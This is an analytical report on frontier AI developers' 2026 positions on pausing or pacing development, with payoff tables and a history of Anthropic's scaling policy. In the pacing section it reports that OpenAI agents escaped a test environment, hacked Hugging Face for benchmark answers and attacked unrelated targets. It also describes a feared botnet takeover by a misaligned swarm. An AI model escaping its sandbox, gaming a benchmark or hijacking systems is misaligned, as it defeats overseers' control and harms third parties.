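# Whether AI developers would accept verifiable commitments to pause or shut down their systems

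## What pause and shutdown commitments are, and why developers hesitate to make them

A pause commitment is an AI developer's promise to stop a defined part of its work for a time, such as training models more capable than those it already has. A shutdown commitment is a promise to take an existing model out of operation. Both matter most for frontier developers, the few companies whose models are at or near the most capable in existence. In 2026 several of them said they would slow down or pause if their rivals verifiably did the same, but by early December none had signed an agreement limiting how fast it develops AI.

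The group of relevant developers is small, but its boundary is unclear. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised the idea of a joint pause, Fortune (2026) identified its main rivals as OpenAI, Google, xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) and Meta. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI were also among the signatories of a July statement on slowing AI, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap.

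### What a developer can stop

A frontier developer decides whether to train a model, whether to use it inside the company, whether to release it to customers, and whether to withdraw it later. The most expensive part of training is pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a mass of data. Outsiders tend to watch the release, but internal use has become at least as important because developers now use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. This trend could end with AI systems designing and training their successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

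A pause is a temporary stop to one or more of these activities, with stated terms for resuming. Most proposals would pause training. The best known is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. It covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Other research and the use of products already on the market could continue, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). A pause can also apply to internal use. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

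Most of the difficulty lies in the terms for resuming. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The company's own most recent delay meets perhaps half that standard. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller experiments, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security. The paused activity and the earliest restart date are clear, but Anthropic alone judges whether it has made enough progress to resume.

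Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that training would continue, but companies would take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. One version of pacing, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, uses checkpoints. When a model reaches a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. A checkpoint can turn into a pause if the developer doesn't have that evidence.

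Some critics think pacing is not enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop the car.

In a shutdown, a developer withdraws a model from internal use, from customers, or both, either temporarily or permanently. Public proposals have mostly not addressed shutdowns. The 2023 letter did not cover existing products, and Anthropic's offer of a joint pause concerns development. A shutdown gives up customers the company already has, whereas a pause puts future income at risk. A developer cannot shut down a model once the public has downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

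### Conditional, verifiable, binding

These three words often travel together in discussions of a pause, as though a promise that had one of the properties had them all.

A conditional commitment takes effect only if named others do the same, while a unilateral commitment holds whatever rivals do. Anthropic's position of June 2026 has two conditions. The company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for checking that developers around the world had really stopped, and if the other developers at or near the frontier then verifiably did so. Because "expect" makes this a forecast rather than a promise, Anthropic could carry on without breaking its word even if both conditions were met. By November Amodei was calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The two statements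 are compatible if he meant a general, open-ended halt, or if he doubts that the June conditions will ever be met, in which case the June offer would have little practical effect.

A commitment is verifiable if outsiders can tell whether the developer is keeping it. Anthropic treated detectability as a separate, lower standard, and thought even detection was much harder for AI than for other technologies, because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. Without verification, a company can promise to stop if its rivals do and never have to follow through, because nobody can establish that the rivals have stopped.

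A developer's commitment is binding if someone else can penalize the developer for breaking it, through a court, a regulator or a contract. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, does not meet this standard. The signatories agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a supervising committee of the board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This provides some outside checking, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may train models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

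Outside assessors working inside Anthropic could probably confirm that staff observe its unilateral 14-day wait, but the wait is not binding. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic may drop the wait whenever it likes. Conversely, a statute against large training runs would bind every developer but achieve little if inspectors could not find the runs.

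### The strategic problem

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that developers are free to slow down tomorrow, but that domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive, planned stock market listings, and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China stand in the way. A simple game illustrates the main difficulty. Two developers, A and B, can each either pause or race. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything each company cares about, including what it would lose in a disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

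| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B pauses, developer A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. So A does better to race whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and end up with 1 each, although both would rather have 3. The 4 represents the lead that a developer could inherit by continuing while others pause, which is the prize Anthropic had in mind when it called the incentive to quietly defect enormous.

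Now lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2 and leave everything else as it was.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A now prefers to pause too, because its payoff is 3 instead of 2. Mutual pausing is now stable, meaning that neither developer gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is also still stable, because a developer that pauses alone drops from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each developer is willing to pause if it is assured that the other will.

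Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing then gives A an expected payoff of 3*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A therefore needs enough assurance to put *p* above one half before pausing is the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing still gives 3*p* but racing gives 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

Danger is the obvious reason the payoff from racing alone might fall, since a lead is worth less to a company that expects to lose control of the system that gives it the lead. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that nobody "wins" by launching a powerful system that may be uncontrollable, and it believed that the companies would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going. This describes an assurance game, though the institute didn't use that term. Axios, by contrast, called the situation of July 2026 a "classic prisoner's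 dilemma". Much of the dispute over pause commitments is about which of these games developers are playing.

The companies' public statements do not settle which game developers are in. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reproduces a July statement in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That is surely true, but it would be true in either game, because pausing alone is the worst outcome in both tables. A company's statement that it would join a general pause does not help much either. In both games a developer gains when its rival stops, so it has a reason to encourage the rival whether or not it means to follow. Stronger evidence would be what a developer did once it was sure that the others had stopped, which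 no one has yet been able to observe.

In the assurance game, verification raises *p*, and that may be enough. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. In the game's terms, *p* is low or unknown. In the prisoner's dilemma, certainty that the rival has paused only makes racing safer, but verification helps if it lets the rival detect cheating and respond. Suppose the payoffs in the first table accrue monthly and the two developers agree to pause for ten months. A developer that keeps the agreement collects 30. If it cheats from the start, and its rival finds out after *m* months and resumes racing, it collects 4*m* + (10 − *m*), or 10 + 3*m*. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than about 6.7 months. This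 calculation assumes that the cheat's advantage ends when the rival discovers it. If a lead in AI lasts, a much shorter deception could be worthwhile.

Developers also have more than one rival. Suppose the second table applies, but the pause fails if even one of four competitors keeps racing. A developer then needs to think it more likely than not that all four will stop. If their decisions are independent, it must be about 84% confident that each one will. This helps to explain why proposals require everyone to take part, and why China comes up so often. The American companies might be in an assurance game with one another and in a prisoner's dilemma with a developer abroad.

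### From the 2023 letter to the statements of 2026

The modern debate began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Six months later its organiser, the physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for frontier developers, based pauses on tests for dangerous capabilities instead of a fixed date. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition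 on superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely; the AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. The companies' own language changed in 2026. Anthropic published its conditional offer in June. In July came the employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which, as The Decoder noted, asked for the ability to brake and not for a stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days later Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic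 announced its delay and Amodei asked for legislation, saying that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

### Three views

One view takes the conditional statements more or less at face value. On this view, developers are already in an assurance game, or the growing danger is moving them into one, and they will pause if their rivals verifiably do.

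Another view is that companies drop promises that turn out to be against their interests. On this view, the payoff from racing alone is still closer to 4 than to 2, and a promise made while its condition is far from being met is weak evidence of what a company would do once it had to keep that promise.

The remaining view is that developers should not agree to slow down together, even if they are willing to. David Sacks, a former Trump official who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argued that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up and that the rules Amodei wants are "regulatory capture", with costs that large labs can absorb but startups cannot. Berkowitz reported that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

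The first two camps disagree mostly about facts: what a developer loses by pausing, how great the shared danger must be before it outweighs the rivalry, what developers did when they stopped in the past, and whether a company that stops can recover its position. They also disagree about who can order a pause and end it, since a chief executive's sincerity matters little if investors or a government can overrule them. Opponents of a joint slowdown ask whether competition law allows rivals to agree to one. Even a developer that wanted such an agreement would need a way to detect hidden training runs and a penalty large enough to keep its rivals in the agreement after one of them had pulled ahead.

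## The view that developers will pause if their rivals verifiably do

Some people take developers at their word when they say they would pause if their rivals verifiably did. They see no contradiction in developers warning that their systems may escape human control while continuing to build them. On this view, each developer expects the others to carry on, so if it stopped alone, it would lose its position and most of the danger would remain. Reliable checks on rivals would remove that reason to continue. Joe Benton, who had recently left one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in September that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence". If they stop, he wrote, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to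 slow down*, 2026).

### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

The most explicit offer is in *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic. They thought AI would probably soon do most of the work of developing AI, while people still chose the direction. Full recursive self-improvement might follow, and they were least certain about what that would mean for safety. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. Those faults could compound as models build their successors, and developers might lack the tools to notice. Favaro and Clark therefore wanted the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing.

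Anthropic's conditions are demanding. It wants verification that the other frontier developers have really stopped, and systems that prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown "to jump ahead in secret". The second condition is harder to satisfy, because even if inspectors confirmed that every party to an agreement had stopped, Anthropic could still object that they had not ruled out a secret project elsewhere.

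A meaningful pause would also need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to agree to stop under the same conditions, so an agreement among American companies alone would not be enough. Anthropic did not specify how many labs, which countries, or how close to the frontier a developer has to be before its refusal matters. This leaves the company considerable discretion to judge whether others have done their part. Anthropic also did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would adjudicate. It did promise to research the missing systems and to meet with policymakers and other companies.

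Favaro and Clark conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but thought this would accomplish much less than a general pause, because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that pausing together would allow. A developer in an assurance game would reason the same way. Favaro and Clark also pointed out that rivals have built verification regimes before, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But they admitted that such regimes took decades to build, and added, "We don't have that long." So even if Anthropic's offer is sincere, it may come to nothing because the verification it depends on may arrive too late.

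The timing attracted suspicion. Fortune noted that Anthropic had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing the week before, at a valuation of $965 billion. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, also noted the timing. This doesn't prove much either way, because a company about to sell shares has little reason to advertise that it might stop developing its product, unless it believes investors will think that unlikely.

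### What the employees asked for

The statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, gave the view much broader support. Its signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, and they did not name a speed, a trigger or a deadline, or promise anything on behalf of their employers. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

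That day the list of signatories held 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. By 2 August the list had grown to 1,324 names, including Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). An estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the signatories at only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

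Senior people were more likely to sign. Those who did included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several of Anthropic's founders. Amodei was the only head of a leading developer among the prominent signatories; Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were not among them. Mowshowitz found SpaceX conspicuously missing.

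Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. OpenAI wrote that acceleration "may be so high that the world will need to pace" AI at some point in the future. It said it hoped to contribute to work on the necessary tools, but did not commit to using them.

The signatories' comments show that people with very different views could accept the wording. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Carroll's colleague Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis, as The Decoder reported. The number of signatures is good evidence that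 people inside these companies want the option to slow AI development, but much weaker evidence of how many would use it.

### From pausing to pacing

In a post quoted by Fortune (2026) on 2 September, Anthropic urged the industry to go beyond preparation and move quickly to a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Ten days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

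Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an alarming incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a benchmark. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and he thought every frontier developer should behave as though the July incident had happened to it.

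Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in the pause proposals of 2023. He argued that nobody could have used the extra time well, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He wrote that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists better operations, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as the other uses he had in mind.

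This is the best argument that the developers' situation has changed since 2023. In the payoff tables of the previous section, a greater risk of disaster lowers the reward for racing alone, and better uses for the time gained by slowing down raise the reward for doing so together. Both changes make the situation less like a prisoner's dilemma and more like an assurance game. The size of the shift depends on how developers weigh the danger against a commercial lead, and Amodei's essay can't show how his rivals weigh them.

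Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which it could take alone. It would give a place inside the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei asked the US government to consider antitrust waivers for this step, according to the Los Angeles Times. Third, he asked the United States and its allies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, so that companies in China and elsewhere do not accelerate while American ones hold back. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, public policy professional Aditya Sinha described four levels of ambition for coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

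The September plan kept a pause only as its most distant possibility. The steps before it would pace development while training continues. Anthropic's only firm commitment concerns access and does not limit how fast the company develops AI.

The commitment is still some evidence that Anthropic is sincere about pausing. In June it had made its willingness to pause conditional on verification, and in September it began to supply some of that verification at its own expense, without waiting for anyone else. A company that planned to cheat on a later agreement would be unwise to give desks, badges and laptops to outsiders who might notice. However, Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

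It is less clear whether the June offer, the strongest conditional offer any developer has made, still stands. When Amodei rejected a stop or pause in November, he gave three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise does not depend on what rivals do, but only Anthropic decides when its condition is met. A verified pause that included China would address the first ground but not the other two. Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined, and suspected his answer would be no. Amodei's answer could be different for a temporary pause, which is what Anthropic offered in June, but he has not given it.

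### What the other chief executives endorsed

Altman went furthest, agreeing with Amodei on the day the essay appeared and promising that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. A day later he wrote that the company did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start building confidence in its safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that various OpenAI executives thought leading labs should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they needed one to build confidence in their safety measures. This is close to a conditional commitment, though labs that are only willing to slow down if needed could easily decide not to.

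Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes Altman as writing, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." He expected progress to remain rapid, but slower than it could be, because monitoring and other safeguards are costly. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI offered a way to measure the pace by publishing how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved over time, and called on other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure indicates progress. A shared measure could help define the trigger that Anthropic left unspecified in June, if developers reported it honestly.

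Hassabis called Amodei's essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own July proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) describes both. Such a body might one day adjudicate a pause, but testing before release would not stop a developer from training a model or using it internally.

Musk's endorsement consisted of the words "Dario is right". He also reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, which again would not restrict training. His other reported actions make the endorsement hard to take at face value. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of SpaceXAI, Meta and Nvidia called Trump in August to block a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs. Musk also had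 a business reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* pointed out.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported "deliberate pacing", independent auditors and efforts to turn the proposals into "more than just talk". But he added the condition that a handful of companies must not control AI, and that both closed and open-source models must be able to thrive. That condition would complicate a pause, because an agreement has to cover more developers when more of them are near the frontier.

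As Sinha pointed out, the endorsements made that weekend named no rate of progress. He also said they required no sacrifice, but Altman's promise to let evaluators in does require one. That promise is also the only part of the replies that outsiders can later check against what a company did.

### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta's position is unclear. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and dozens of his colleagues signed the July statement, but the reported call to Trump suggests that the company's leadership opposed at least one form of shared oversight. Zuckerberg could object to that form of oversight and still join a verified pause, though he has made no known offer to do so.

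China matters more, because Anthropic's June condition requires labs in several countries to take part. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissing Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper does not speak for Chinese developers, but none of them is known to have offered to pause. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* described two of them, Zhipu and Moonshot, as still "turning the crank".

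Chinese developers' silence is weak evidence that they would refuse a fair offer, since nobody has made them one. In June Anthropic spoke of labs stopping "under the same conditions", but Amodei's later plan combines coordination with China and continued export controls on advanced chips. Sinha noted the tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead. A Chinese developer that paused on those terms would be agreeing to stay behind. Trump, whose government would have to conduct any such negotiation, rejected a significant slowdown within days of the essay.

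The table shows the public positions as of early December. The last column covers limits on the speed of development, which the White House Accord does not impose.

| Developer | What it has indicated it would accept | Condition | What binds it to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A slowdown or temporary pause (June); pacing without a halt to training (September) | For a pause, frontier developers in several countries verifiably do the same; for industry-wide pacing, coordination with government support | Nothing; its commitment to evaluators is voluntary and covers access |
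| OpenAI | Slower progress, without stopping; a coordinated voluntary slowdown, according to some executives | Leading labs coordinate, if a slowdown is needed to build confidence in safety | Nothing; its promise on evaluators is also voluntary |
| Google DeepMind | Pacing, with tests before release | Hassabis favours an industry-wide standards body | Nothing |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Pacing in principle; review of models by rivals before release | None stated | Nothing |
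| Microsoft | "Deliberate pacing" and independent auditors | A few companies must not control AI | Nothing |
| Meta | No known company offer, though some senior staff want tools for pacing | None stated | Nothing |
| Chinese developers | No known offer | None stated | Nothing |

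## The view that companies drop promises that become costly

Sceptics give the 2026 offers little weight. They argue that a voluntary promise barely constrains a company until it applies, and that the company can then rewrite it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that every AI company he could recall promising an expensive safety measure had reneged "as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he allowed was Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind so that he could sell it to Google with an ethics board, though according to Yudkowsky, Google then broke its promises about the board. The event sceptics now cite most came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed a promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026)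 quotes Yudkowsky's remarks among many reactions to the removal.

### The pause clause of 2023

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, with stricter security and safeguards at each higher level. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for their level.

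The policy also set out how a pause would start and end. Anthropic would test a model at least every three months, and whenever its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were designed to trigger early, with a sixfold margin before the danger point. If a model triggered them and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had either shown that the alarm was false or put the next level's containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. These commitments were far more specific than its June 2026 offer, although Anthropic was the judge in both cases.

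A footnote said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. Another passage allowed a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Ordinary commercial competition was not a ground for loosening the policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the policy as one the company was adopting "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps its most notable aspect.

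But from the start, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

### How the clause loosened

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024, with smaller revisions in March and May 2025. In version 2.2, Anthropic still promised that if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security, it would pause training until that security was in place. But under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The exception could now be triggered by a careless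 competitor, whereas before it had required a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic changed other requirements too. Looking back on the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. The new version extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Version 2.1 ended the commitment to define the next level's tests before reaching the current one. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. A critical post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), appeared that month as the company prepared to release Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger ASL-3.

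Each change had a respectable reason. Three days is trivial, and Anthropic argued that rushed tests were worse tests. On insiders, it argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. Still, Anthropic relaxed requirements that proved awkward, as a sceptic would predict. The best evidence on the other side is ASL-3, where Anthropic built the safeguards it had promised and applied them when it could not rule out the danger. By its own account the burden was reasonable, so this shows only that the company kept a promise when doing so was manageable.

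### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general commitment to pause when safeguards fall short. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

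Anthropic's unilateral commitments are modest. It will maintain its existing ASL-3 protections and work on its published Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it distinguishes from hard commitments. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it considers the risk justified. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing a danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers very capable models and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

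Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. For instance, Anthropic has moved security against theft by states from its own future obligations to its advice for the industry.

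An appendix sets out what remains of the promise to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
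| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The second promise is a conditional commitment of the kind under debate, and Anthropic wrote it four months before its June offer. It requires rivals to be demonstrably safe but not to stop. The table leaves out some cases, including the one where the pressure to race is greatest, in which a competitor with poor safeguards is close behind. Anthropic is then neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful rivals, so the appendix does not require it to delay.

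Anthropic has also narrowed the test that triggers its promises to delay. "Highly capable" originally described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, kept the appendix but says a model would not meet the test if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. The company wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may not be that. But under the narrower test, AI could speed up research a great deal without triggering the promises.

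In the other direction, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, and described this as a clarification. A company is always free to consider pausing, so the sentence shows Anthropic's attitude but is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Futurism reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the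 chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

In a post published with the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. The thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. This weakened Anthropic's hopes of using a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act.

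The political climate had also turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy and preferred to change the policy openly before reaching those levels.

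According to Williams and Freund's summary, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that a company has a motive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger ruinous costs. A strict promise can therefore lead the company to assess its own risks less honestly. This seems right to me as a general point about incentives, and it applies to any pause whose trigger the developer measures itself.

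### What the critics answered

Few critics thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had once promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objected that people had relied on the promise. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. When a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the clause. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that those conditions would never change.

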